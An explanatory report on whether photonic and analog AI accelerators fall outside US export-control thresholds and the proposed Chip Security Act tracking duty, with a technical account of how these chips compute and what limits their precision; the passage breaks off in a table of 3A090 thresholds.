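# Photonic and analog AI accelerators and the reach of chip governance rules

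## What do AI chip rules require, and how might optical or analog chips fall outside them?

An AI accelerator is a chip specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nearly all accelerators in commercial use are digital, including Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units and Huawei's Ascend chips. They represent numbers as bits and multiply them with transistor logic. A smaller group of companies and laboratories builds photonic, or optical, accelerators, which multiply with light, and analog in-memory accelerators, which multiply inside a memory array by adding electrical currents or charges. The United States based its export rules for AI chips on the performance figures of digital hardware, and Congress is close to adding a duty to track those chips after export. Optical and analog accelerators might fall outside both, which would matter if they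 could also perform the computations that leading AI models need.

### Accelerators, training and inference

A neural network layer turns a list of numbers x into a new list y, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs: yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ. The weights w are numbers the model has learned. Each term in the sum takes a multiplication followed by an addition, together called a multiply-accumulate (MAC). A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights and needs that many MACs for each token (a word or part of one). A large model has hundreds of weight tables this size or larger.

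Inference is the use of a finished model. Data passes forward through fixed weights, which takes roughly one MAC per weight per token. Training produces the weights. Each training step runs the same forward pass, then a backward pass that calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and then adjusts every weight slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as many MACs as the forward pass. For a model with 100 billion weights, all active for every token, inference takes around 10¹¹ MACs per token and training takes around 3 × 10¹¹. Training on ten trillion tokens takes some 3 × 10²⁴ MACs, which is why developers use thousands of accelerators at once.

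An optical or analog chip that is too imprecise to train a model may still be able to run one, which is called inference. Inference can also pose risks, because a developer who can run a strong model cheaply can run many copies of it. It also makes up much of the computing in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the scored results.

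Governments took an interest in accelerators because they are physical goods, which are easier to control than data and algorithms that can be easily copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the standard account of the four properties that make computing power governable. Large training clusters are detectable, governments can withhold chips, officials can count chips and rate their speed, and very few firms design advanced chips, manufacture them and build the machines used to make them.

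### Licensing by performance, and tracking after export

Export licensing is the older kind of rule, and it is already in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, lists advanced AI chips under entry 3A090. Whether a chip is listed depends mainly on its total processing performance, which is calculated from the number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) it performs per second and the bit length of the numbers it processes. A company that wants to send a listed chip to a restricted country must apply for a license. US law lets the Commerce Department allow or block such exports without input from Congress, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

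BIS has recently extended licensing from the sale of chips to their use. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a rule, effective November 19, 2026, under which some chip exports need a license if they are going to a data center abroad that does a lot of computing for firms based in China or certain other countries. An operator may also need a license to start serving a Chinese-headquartered company with covered chips it already owns. The rule applies only to chips that BIS covers, so a data center that used only other chips would not need a license under it.

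Licensing applies when chips are sold, so it can miss smuggling that happens later. For example, a distributor might legally buy chips for a site in Southeast Asia and then move them to China. One proposed solution is a chip security mechanism, a feature of the chip or a procedure around it that lets someone confirm the chip is still where it should be. In the best-known version, the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, and the delay indicates how far apart they are. US lawmakers have taken up this idea in the Chip Security Act.

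### The Chip Security Act, May 2025 to December 2026

Before the Chip Security Act existed, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, wanted chips to report their rough location and not start without a proper export license, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Only the location requirement went into the bill. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it as H.R. 3447 on May 15, 2025, with Foster and six others as original co-sponsors. The eight sponsors are evenly split between the parties, according to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas leads the Senate version.

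The introduced text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It required license holders to report credible signs of diversion or tampering. The Secretary also had to study further measures, including ways to check what work a chip is doing and ways to alter how illegally acquired chips function.

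Later drafts gave companies more ways to comply. A July 2025 draft in the House Rules Committee's files counts periodic on-site audits and company certifications as security mechanisms, so a chip could meet the requirement without dedicated electronics. Huizenga's (2025) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* would have attached the Act to that year's defense bill, but the Act was still in committee the following spring.

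On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text of the Chip Security Act. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the action log in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) and the sponsor's announcement both give a recorded vote of 42 to 0. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The indictment helped the bill advance, and the softer wording of the new text probably did too. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compared the committee text with the original and found that the main deadline had moved from 180 days to one year and that "shall" had become "may" for the more advanced mechanisms. Rehman disclaims any legal training, but the comparison is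 accurate. On the longest reading of the committee text, enhanced mechanisms might arrive four years after enactment.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that same month and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster disputes that. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said in technical conversations that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that Nvidia neither confirmed his account nor answered requests for comment.

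In June, Huizenga again tried to add the duty to the defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is the fullest public account of what the duty might look like. Commerce would have a year to write a final rule. It could accept audits, attestations by a trusted company, signal-based location checks or other methods, and could vary the method by region and company. The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware, and it would not apply to chips inside the United States. The House passed its defense bill in July without comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff.

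The Senate became the better route. According to *Tech* (2026), a July 15 news item posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the Act would enter the Senate defense bill through the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the bill's leaders assemble. The amendment would also include the AI OVERWATCH Act, on congressional review of chip exports, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. Much about the Senate bill was still unsettled, according to the item, because Democrats had just voted against opening debate on it. In late August, Semafor was still reporting White House opposition to the three bills.

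The politics had changed by November, when Nvidia was under scrutiny over Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities were investigating for alleged chip smuggling, and members of both parties wanted the bills in the final package. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration was engaging with lawmakers but had not endorsed the measures. On December 4, Bloomberg's Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott had given negotiators the last approval they needed, and that the three bills had come through with minimal changes.

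As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is likely to become law but has not yet done so. Negotiators have not released the final text, and Congress still has to pass the defense authorization package, as it has every year for half a century. If the one-year deadline stays in the final text, exporters may face no binding requirement until the end of 2027. Nvidia has already acted on its own. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes Nvidia's November 30 decision to make some overseas cloud providers use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips a customer has and where they are. This is Nvidia's own condition for doing business, so a competitor with a different kind of chip need not adopt it.

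Neither the European Union nor China appears to have a comparable requirement in force. The EU controls exports of sensitive technology through licenses, but its rules do not require chipmakers to build in or arrange location checks.

### Two gaps

One worry about optical and analog chips is that they may fall outside the definitions in AI chip rules. If a chip's performance figure is below the threshold in 3A090, or if nobody can agree on how to compute that figure for a device that multiplies with light, the rule may not cover the chip. Its maker could then ship it without a license. The Chip Security Act takes its scope mostly from the same export control list, so the chip probably would not need a security mechanism either.

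The other worry is that an accelerator may meet the definition but lack hardware that a tracking scheme relies on, such as protected storage for a cryptographic identity.

Under the US proposals, the definitional gap looks more serious than the lack of an acceptable mechanism. Once the rule took effect, a seller could not lawfully export a covered chip without such a mechanism, though the June text allows audits as an alternative. A chip outside the definition poses no legal problem for anyone. Commerce could still cover such a chip under the June text, which extends to "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items," but an official would have to decide to apply that language.

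Missing tracking mechanisms matter more for goals beyond export control. Rehman suggests that records of where advanced chips are and who uses them could later be used to verify an international treaty on AI. Such a treaty would need to account for computing power in every country, so a large cluster of untracked optical accelerators would leave as big a gap in a friendly country as in a hostile one.

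### Why new hardware could loosen control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that compute governance becomes less effective as hardware and algorithms improve, because a given capability then takes fewer chips. A change in the type of hardware would also affect the four properties that make compute governable. Regulators rate digital chips by counting operations at a stated precision, which is difficult for an analog device with no fixed precision. If a useful accelerator did not need the most advanced factories, more firms in more countries could make it, and the supply chain would be less concentrated. Lower power consumption would make a training site harder to spot.

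Photonic and analog chips would weaken regulators' control only if they performed well and were made in large numbers. A photonic processor that exists only as a few laboratory systems, or that cannot be used in training, does not reduce that control. New technologies also tend to start with a handful of producers, which makes the supply chain even narrower for a while.

Strict rules may also push buyers toward hardware that the rules do not reach. A former congressman makes this argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export regime as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American components. He expects the same to happen with chips. The analogy has some force, but the piece is advocacy against the bill, and its evidence of substitution is Huawei's shipment of 572,000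 digital accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. If American rules drive customers elsewhere, they can buy conventional chips like these, and optical hardware would have to beat those as well as Nvidia's.

Huizenga's June text makes some allowance for the problem. Commerce would assess each year how competitive foreign chips of the covered class are. It could waive the security requirements if they unduly burdened American companies and existing export powers had not dealt with large volumes of such chips that escaped the requirements. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver, with quantitative analysis.

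### Who would gain from a gap

Foreign buyers of American or European chips stand to gain most directly if optical accelerators fall outside the rules. A Chinese laboratory that cannot obtain Nvidia's best products could legally buy an uncovered optical accelerator, without smuggling or tracking. So could a Malaysian cloud company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and now has to consider the November rule. A European seller answers first to its national licensing authority, and US law applies only if the chip falls under American jurisdiction, for example because of the technology used to make it.

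A Chinese developer using Chinese chips imports no American accelerators, so it needs no American license, and the Chip Security Act would place no mechanism on its hardware. The same already applies to Huawei's digital chips. Such a developer is limited by how many good chips Chinese factories can make, which is why the United States also restricts chipmaking equipment and why the MATCH Act would press allies to do the same. Optical or analog chips would help only if China could make them with the tools it has and get more useful work out of them than out of ordinary chips.

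A startup designing optical or analog chips may want to avoid the cost of compliance. Under the June text, the tracking duty falls on the company that designs a chip, not the factory that makes it. A startup selling only to American customers would face neither export licensing nor tracking. One that sold abroad would have to arrange audits or location checks without the staff and existing software that Nvidia has, and might prefer to keep its product below the threshold or outside the data-center market. That incentive could grow, since Foster told MIT Technology Review that next year he will propose requiring a license to operate an advanced processor, which each chip would have to verify before connecting. Periodic audits would not meet that requirement, so the chip or the system around it would need a way to check the license.

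## How do optical and analog accelerators compute?

Optical and analog accelerators calculate a neural network layer's weighted sums with a physical process instead of binary logic. In an optical chip, a beam can pass through an element that transmits 80 percent of its power, which multiplies the input power by 0.8. In an analog memory array, a voltage across a resistor drives a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. The numbers exist as continuous quantities for a few nanoseconds. Digital circuits prepare them beforehand and read them afterwards.

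A layer with two inputs, x = (0.5, 1.0), and two outputs can illustrate how both kinds of chip compute. The weights are 0.8 and 0.4 for output 1, and 0.2 and 0.6 for output 2. The correct outputs are 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.7.

### A matrix product in light

The inputs are stored as bits in memory. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input into a voltage that drives a modulator, a device that dims a laser beam by a controlled amount. A common modulator, the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, splits the beam into two arms, delays the light in one arm slightly and joins the arms again. If the two waves arrive in step, all the light comes out, and if they are half a wavelength apart, they cancel. For a phase difference φ, the transmitted fraction is cos²(φ/2), so an input of 0.5 needs φ = 90° and a weight of 0.8 needs about 53°.

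Suppose the chip has two lasers of 1 milliwatt (mW) each, at slightly different wavelengths. The product then takes four steps:

1. The input modulators dim the beams to 0.5 mW and 1.0 mW.
2. A splitter sends half of each beam to each output row, so both rows receive 0.25 mW and 0.5 mW.
3. The weight elements in row 1 transmit 0.8 and 0.4 of what arrives, which leaves 0.2 mW and 0.2 mW. Those in row 2 transmit 0.2 and 0.6, which leaves 0.05 mW and 0.3 mW.
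4. A photodetector at the end of each row produces a current proportional to all the light that reaches it, 0.4 mW in row 1 and 0.35 mW in row 2.

The detector adds the powers of the beams. Because of the splitter, 0.5 mW represents an output of 1.0, so the two readings are 0.8 and 0.7. An amplifier turns each current into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns the voltage back into bits. *LightMat-HP* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with two modulators in series for each product and a combiner that merges the wavelengths. The wavelengths have to differ because beams of the same wavelength would interfere, and the detector would no longer measure the sum of their powers.

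Light power cannot be negative, but about half the weights in a neural network are. Designers usually give each output two detectors and subtract one current from the other, so a weight of −0.4 sends more light to the detector whose current is subtracted. Other designs store numbers in the amplitude of the light wave and use a phase shift of half a wavelength as a minus sign. The chip must mix this signal with a reference beam to read it, which makes the receiver more complicated.

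### Hardware for the weights

Designs differ mostly in step 3. The interferometer mesh is the mainstream choice, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). An interferometer with two inputs and two outputs rotates a pair of wave amplitudes by an adjustable angle, and a grid of them can perform any lossless transformation of many beams. Two such grids with a column of attenuators between them can apply any matrix, up to an overall scale. In the example, the first grid would rotate the two amplitudes by about 40°, the attenuators would cut the second amplitude to 38 percent, and the second grid would rotate by about 32° in the opposite direction.

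Meshes are flexible, but they lose light and consume power. Most set their phases with small heaters, which use about 10 to 20 mW each, according to *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A 64 × 64 mesh with one heater per weight would need 41 to 82 watts just to hold its weights. In an N × N mesh, the light also passes through up to N + 1 splitters. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) assumes a loss of 0.23 decibels for each splitter with heaters. At N = 64, that leaves about 3 percent of the light, before accounting for its division among the outputs.

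Microrings are much smaller, each a loop of waveguide a few micrometers across that picks out one wavelength. Slightly retuning a ring changes how much of that wavelength it diverts. Every input has its own wavelength, and every output has a bank of rings, one per input. The available range of wavelengths limits this design. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues calculate that the rings need a usable spectrum of about ten times the number of inputs times the sampling rate. For 100 inputs at 10 billion samples per second, that comes to 10 terahertz, while the standard telecom band spans about 4 terahertz. Rings also drift with temperature, so they need constant correction.

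Photonic crossbars avoid the wavelength limit by sending light from each input to each output through a separate absorber. However, in an N × N crossbar, only 1/N² of each input's light reaches a given output. With the component values that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume, a 64 × 64 crossbar with volatile weights would need about 44 mW of laser light per input at 1 billion samples per second and about 165 mW at 10 billion. They say on-chip lasers typically emit less than 100 mW.

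Free-space optical accelerators send light through air or glass rather than along a flat chip. The beams spread out, pass through a panel of weights and converge on detectors, which leaves room for very wide vectors. Lumai, a company that grew out of the University of Oxford, uses this approach, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Lumai Lands Funds to Push 3D Optical Computing*. A related design called a diffractive network passes light through a stack of patterned plates. It needs almost no power, but the patterns are fixed once made, so the device can do only the task it was trained for unless the designer replaces the plates with programmable panels.

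Dense modulators are an attempt to fit wide vectors on a chip by shrinking the optical elements. SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup Neurophos gets $110M to replace electrons with photons* (2026) reports Neurophos's claim that it can fit more than a million micron-scale elements on one chip, each 10,000 times smaller than existing ones.

In some designs, the weights arrive as a second stream of light rather than being stored in the chip, and the multiplication happens when the two streams meet. If waves with amplitudes a and b meet at a splitter, one detector behind it measures (a + b)²/2 and the other measures (a − b)²/2, so their readings differ by 2ab, twice the product. For a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the detectors read 0.845 and 0.045, which differ by 0.8. Each detector pair can add up charge over many products before it is read. *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (Hamerly, 2026) reports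 a 256 × 256 array of this kind from the startup Opticore.

Some products sold as photonic computing use light for only part of the arithmetic. Han and colleagues classify the 2025 processor from Lightmatter, an American company, as an interferometer mesh, but Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues describe it as broadcasting the inputs optically and weighting and accumulating them electronically. The second description is more likely to be right because it is more specific, and *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* also says the chip modulates inputs optically and accumulates electronically. Lightmatter had earlier presented a 64 × 64 mesh, which may explain the confusion.

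### A matrix product inside a memory array

Analog in-memory computing stores the weights where the multiplication happens. The memory is a grid of wires, called a crossbar, with a programmable cell at each crossing whose conductance represents a weight. Voltages on one set of wires represent the inputs. Each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage across it (Ohm's law), and currents flowing into a shared wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law). *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) gives the standard equation for the output current, Iᵢ = Σⱼ GᵢⱼVⱼ, where G is the conductances and V the voltages.

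In the example, a weight of 1.0 can be represented by a conductance of 10 microsiemens and an input of 1.0 by 0.1 volts. The cells for output 1 then hold 8 and 4 microsiemens, and the input voltages are 0.05 and 0.1 volts. The resulting currents are 0.4 and 0.4 microamperes, which add up to 0.8 on the shared wire. For output 2, the currents are 0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.7. Negative weights need a pair of cells and a subtraction, as in the optical case.

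How well this works in practice depends on the type of cell. A resistive cell is a thin oxide layer in which a voltage pulse grows or breaks a conducting filament. Ions move partly at random, so the same pulse gives a different conductance each time. A phase-change cell contains a spot of material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy, and heat pulses set the mixture. Melting the spot takes a lot of energy and wears it out, and the glassy part slowly becomes more resistive after writing. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) reports that both types typically have less than 6 bits of precision, so many designs keep a digital processor to correct the analog result. The paper models a molecular film that might reach 14 bits.

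Flash cells trap electrons in an insulated layer of a transistor, and the amount of trapped charge determines how well the transistor conducts. Manufacturers know flash well, and it holds charge for years, but writing is slow and needs high voltages. In flash, phase-change and resistive cells, current does not rise in proportion to voltage, so doubling the input voltage does not double the product. *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025) notes that accelerators with such cells use only two voltage levels, on and off. They feed in a number one bit at a time, or as a pulse whose length represents its value. Both methods make an 8-bit input take longer.

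Each capacitor-based cell stores a weight bit in ordinary static memory (SRAM) and charges a small capacitor only if the weight bit and the input bit are both 1. The array then connects all the capacitors to one wire, which settles at the average of their voltages. For example, if two cells both store 1 and receive inputs of 1 and 0, one capacitor is at 1 volt and the other at 0, so the wire settles at 0.5 volts, which represents one match out of two. Digital logic shifts and adds the results for the different bit positions. The weight doesn't drift because it is a digital bit, and the size of a metal capacitor varies much less than the conductance of a filament. However, each cell takes more area and loses its content without power. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) lists several research chips of this type.

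A crossbar with feedback amplifiers can settle into the solution x of the equation Ax = b, according to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026). Most optical arrays lack this ability. A digital chip needs many MACs to solve the same equation, so a MAC count is a poor measure of what a crossbar does when used this way.

### How throughput scales

An array with N inputs and N outputs contains N² cells, and each cell performs one MAC per cycle. At f cycles per second:

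MACs per second = N × N × f

A 64 × 64 array at 1 gigahertz (GHz) therefore performs about 4.1 trillion MACs per second, and a 256 × 256 array at the same speed performs about 65.5 trillion. A million cells at 100 GHz, the speed Neurophos claims, would perform 10¹⁷ MACs per second.

Publications count operations differently. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues count the multiplication and the addition in each multiply-accumulate (MAC) separately, so an N × N array used f times per second performs 2 × N² × f operations per second. By this count, the 64 × 64 array performs 8.2 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Other publications count a MAC as one operation. Lightmatter's processor has four 128 × 128 arrays and a stated rate of 65.5 TOPS, which implies that each cell is used 1 billion times per second if a MAC counts as one operation, or 500 million times if it counts as two.

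The formula gives a peak rate. If an array takes in 8-bit numbers one bit at a time, it needs eight cycles for each full product, and the useful rate falls to an eighth of the peak. The rate also falls when a layer does not fill the array, or when the array stops to load new weights.

Large arrays are attractive because the number of MACs grows with N² while the number of converters grows with N. In *Netcast* (2022), a design in which a server sends weights over optical fiber to a small device, the electrical energy for an N × N layer grows with N, so the energy per MAC falls as 1/N. An earlier design study, *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018), estimated a reasonable near-term energy use of a few picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per output, shared among all the inputs to that output.

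### Noise and effective bits

An analog signal that carries 8 bits must have 256 distinguishable levels, compared with two for a digital wire, so it needs a much higher signal-to-noise ratio. Engineers measure the precision of an analog computation in effective bits, roughly the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the relative error. In *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021), an error of 6 percent corresponds to 4 bits and an error of 0.2 percent to about 9.

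Shot noise limits the precision of optical chips. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a detector in a given time varies at random. For an average of P photons, the typical variation is √P, so the signal-to-noise ratio is P/√P = √P. *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation* (2023) gives this relation as the shot-noise limit. Each additional bit of precision halves the relative error and takes four times as many photons, so going from 4 bits to 8 takes 256 times as much light. An ideal detector needs about 280 photons per output for a 6 percent error and 250,000 for 0.2 percent.

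The photons are shared across the whole sum, so doubling the length of a dot product ideally halves the number of photons each element needs for the same output precision, according to *Optical Transformers* (2023). This explains how the 2021 experiment could use less than one photon per multiplication. The experiment's error fell to about 0.2 percent at two photons per multiplication, and more light did not reduce it further because shot noise was no longer the main source of error.

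In many optical chips, the amplifier behind the detector adds more noise than the photons do. This noise does not depend on brightness, so doubling the laser power halves the relative error. Each extra bit of precision therefore takes twice the light, instead of the four times needed when photon noise dominates. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues model this case and find that the signal must be about 43.5 times larger than the noise to match a digital system with 8-bit inputs and outputs and 4-bit weights. In an electronic array, thermal noise in the resistors and amplifiers has the same effect.

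Unlike noise, drift and manufacturing error can't be reduced with a brighter laser. Warm heaters disturb neighboring components, interferometer arms come out slightly unequal, and phase-change cells shift after writing. Han and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation in which a 16-input interferometer network with two hidden layers lost up to 38 decibels of light, and its accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits fell by as much as 84.6 percent. Companies address these errors with calibration. Lightmatter's chief executive writes in *A New Kind of Computer* that the company's processor actively stabilizes each of roughly a million photonic components.

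The last limit on precision is the analog-to-digital converter (ADC). A sum of 64 products of 8-bit numbers can need 22 bits to represent exactly, but a typical ADC returns 8. Most sums fall near the middle of the range, so designers clip the rare extreme values and use the 8 bits for the rest. Lightmatter amplifies the analog signal before the ADC so that small differences register, then divides the output by the same factor digitally. It also scales each block of numbers by the block's largest value and stores that scale separately. This scaling makes better use of the limited range but doesn't make the analog step more precise.

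A chip's effective bits can also differ from the bit length of the numbers it processes. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026), by Liu, Hua and colleagues at Lightelligence, reports an average accuracy of 7.61 bits for the company's Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine (PACE), a 64 × 64 optical accelerator. Physics World describes PACE's inputs as 64-entry binary vectors, meaning that each entry is a single bit. Both can be true because each output is a sum of 64 products, which can take many more than two values.

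Software can trade speed for precision. Repeating a calculation four times and averaging the results halves the random noise but uses four times the energy. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) proposes letting the program choose the precision of each operation, since some parts of a network tolerate noise better than others. A chip can also split 8-bit numbers into 4-bit halves, compute the four partial products separately and combine them digitally. Splitting helps only if the analog part is already accurate, because the digital step multiplies the most significant partial product, including its error, by 256.

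### What conversion costs

The energy for an ADC conversion roughly doubles with each extra bit, and at high resolution thermal noise pushes the factor toward four. For an 8-bit converter running at 1 billion samples per second, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume 15 femtojoules (0.015 picojoules) for each of the 256 levels, or 3.8 picojoules per conversion. Dividing this by the 64 inputs of a 64 × 64 array gives 0.06 picojoules per MAC.

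The converters' share of the power depends on speed. The model includes a DAC, an amplifier and an ADC for each channel. With its 8-bit figures, the two converters use about 20 percent of these components' combined power at 1 billion samples per second and about 85 percent at 10 billion, and the amplifier uses the rest. These shares follow from assumed component values and leave out the laser and the weights.

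Power figures for measured systems are less detailed. Lightmatter's processor uses 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, so light is about 2 percent of the total. Producing that light would take about 18 watts of electricity at the 9 percent laser efficiency that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume. For PACE, *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) cites 4.21 TOPS per watt without the laser and 2.38 with it, which makes the laser about 43 percent of the power. Neither set of figures separates converters from the other electronics. *Optical Transformers* concludes more generally that the electrical energy used to load and detect data usually exceeds the optical energy used for the MACs.

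High clock speeds make conversion harder. An array with 1,000 outputs at 100 GHz would need 1,000 ADCs running at that rate. Even if the energy per conversion stayed at the model's value for 10 billion samples per second, 8-bit ADCs alone would draw about 1,300 watts. A designer can avoid most of this power draw by accumulating many cycles as charge on the detector and converting only the total, or by accepting 4-bit outputs, which would cut it to about 80 watts.

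### Loading and rewriting weights

Arrays are small compared with the models they are supposed to run. A 64 × 64 array holds 4,096 of the 16.8 million weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, so a chip needs 4,096 such arrays for that layer or must load one array with new weights 4,096 times.

| Weight element | Time to write | Wear | Keeps its value without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on an interferometer or ring | Microseconds or longer | Little | No |
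| Lithium niobate modulator | About 17 picoseconds | Little | No |
| Optical phase-change cell | About 250 nanoseconds | Limited life | Yes |
| Magneto-optic cell | About 1 nanosecond | No loss after 2.4 billion cycles | Yes |
| Flash cell | Microseconds to milliseconds | Roughly 10,000 to 100,000 cycles | Yes |
| Electronic resistive or phase-change cell | Tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per pulse, often several pulses | Varies widely by material | Yes |
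| SRAM cell with capacitor | About a nanosecond | Practically none | No |

Han and colleagues collected the phase-change and magneto-optic figures from laboratory devices, while the flash, resistive and SRAM rows give typical values. The lithium niobate figure comes from *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate*, which reports weight updates at 60 GHz in a device with only two modulators. Han and colleagues found no non-volatile optical technology that combines high speed, low energy, long life and good precision. The magneto-optic cell, for example, is fast and durable but stores only about 3.5 bits.

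Slow writes waste the array's speed. At 250 nanoseconds per cell, writing 4,096 phase-change cells one after another takes about 1 millisecond, enough time for a 1 GHz array to compute a million products. Writing a whole row at once cuts this to 16 microseconds, which is still 16,000 clock cycles. Such an array is worthwhile if the same weights are used for many inputs in a row. Endurance is a second limit. A ferroelectric optical cell in the same review survived more than 100,000 write cycles, but at one rewrite per millisecond it would reach 100,000 in 100 seconds. Both limits affect training most because it changes every weight at every step.

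Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have the same problem during inference because their attention steps multiply two matrices that both depend on the input. The array has no fixed weights to store, so it has to rewrite its cells for each new input or leave the step to digital circuits. Designs that stream weights as light avoid the rewriting, but they have to fetch every weight from digital memory and convert it each time they use it.

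### What stays digital

PACE, for example, surrounds its optical core with a lot of ordinary electronics. According to Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine*, each matrix product begins when converters turn input values from on-chip SRAM into analog values for the modulators. The light crosses the core in 150 picoseconds, about a twentieth of the 3-nanosecond cycle reported by Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*. Logic, memory and control sit on a separate electronic chip in the same package.

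Memory stays digital because optics has no equivalent of dense, cheap storage. Nick Harris, the chief executive of Lightmatter, writes that finding a scalable replacement for conventional DRAM (the main memory of computers) remains an unsolved problem. He also says that memory access and data movement take at least as much energy and time in AI work as the computation. A photonic core that used no energy to multiply would therefore cut total energy use by half at most.

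Nonlinear functions are the other main difficulty. After each matrix product, a network applies a nonlinear function, for instance by setting negative values to zero. Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. Light beams pass through each other without interacting in ordinary materials, so most systems convert the signal to digital form, apply the function and convert back. Researchers have built optical versions from graphene and other special materials, mostly at small scale, but Han and colleagues note that unstable responses and difficult manufacturing still limit them.

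Electronic circuits also schedule the tiles, correct for temperature and exchange data with the host computer. Lightmatter's package combines a million photonic components with 50 billion transistors, and each server holds up to eight Lightmatter processors and two ordinary Intel processors.

Designers can also divide a network between technologies. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues ran the small first layer of an image classifier on a photonic multiplier and the larger later layers on IBM's phase-change memory chip. Together they reached 97.7 percent accuracy, about one point below the digital version. The researchers split the network this way because the first layer needs few weights but many multiply-accumulate operations, which suits optics, while the later layers need more weights than a photonic circuit can hold.

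### Light for moving data

Optical interconnects use light to carry data between chips, servers or racks, but they do no arithmetic. A modulator encodes bits in a beam, which travels through a fiber or waveguide to a detector that recovers them. Because the signal uses only a few well-separated levels, it avoids most of the precision problems above. Data centers have used optical links for years, and chipmakers are moving the optics closer to the processor to save power.

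Optical processors and optical interconnects both use lasers, modulators and detectors, and some companies develop both, so reports about "photonic AI chips" can refer to either. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* presents Passage, the company's interconnect, as production hardware. Lightmatter's chief executive calls the photonic processor a look ahead and says that connecting millions of chips is the problem to solve today. A graphics processor that uses Passage still multiplies with transistors, so its MAC rate and bit length mean the same as on any other digital chip.

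## Do current export-control definitions cover these chips?

US export rules probably cover an optical or analog accelerator that is fast enough and has digital circuits in the same package, but a seller could use the wording to argue otherwise. Entry 3A090 applies to integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" that reach certain performance thresholds. Most optical and analog chips are still too slow for this ambiguity to matter, though a few products are close to the lower thresholds.

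### The thresholds

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's peak speed, weighted by precision:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of MACs per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting a MAC as two operations. Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area", which is the area in square millimeters of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised transistors that manufacturers adopted at about 16 nanometers (nm). eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online copy of the list, gives the following thresholds as of August 12, 2026.

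| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

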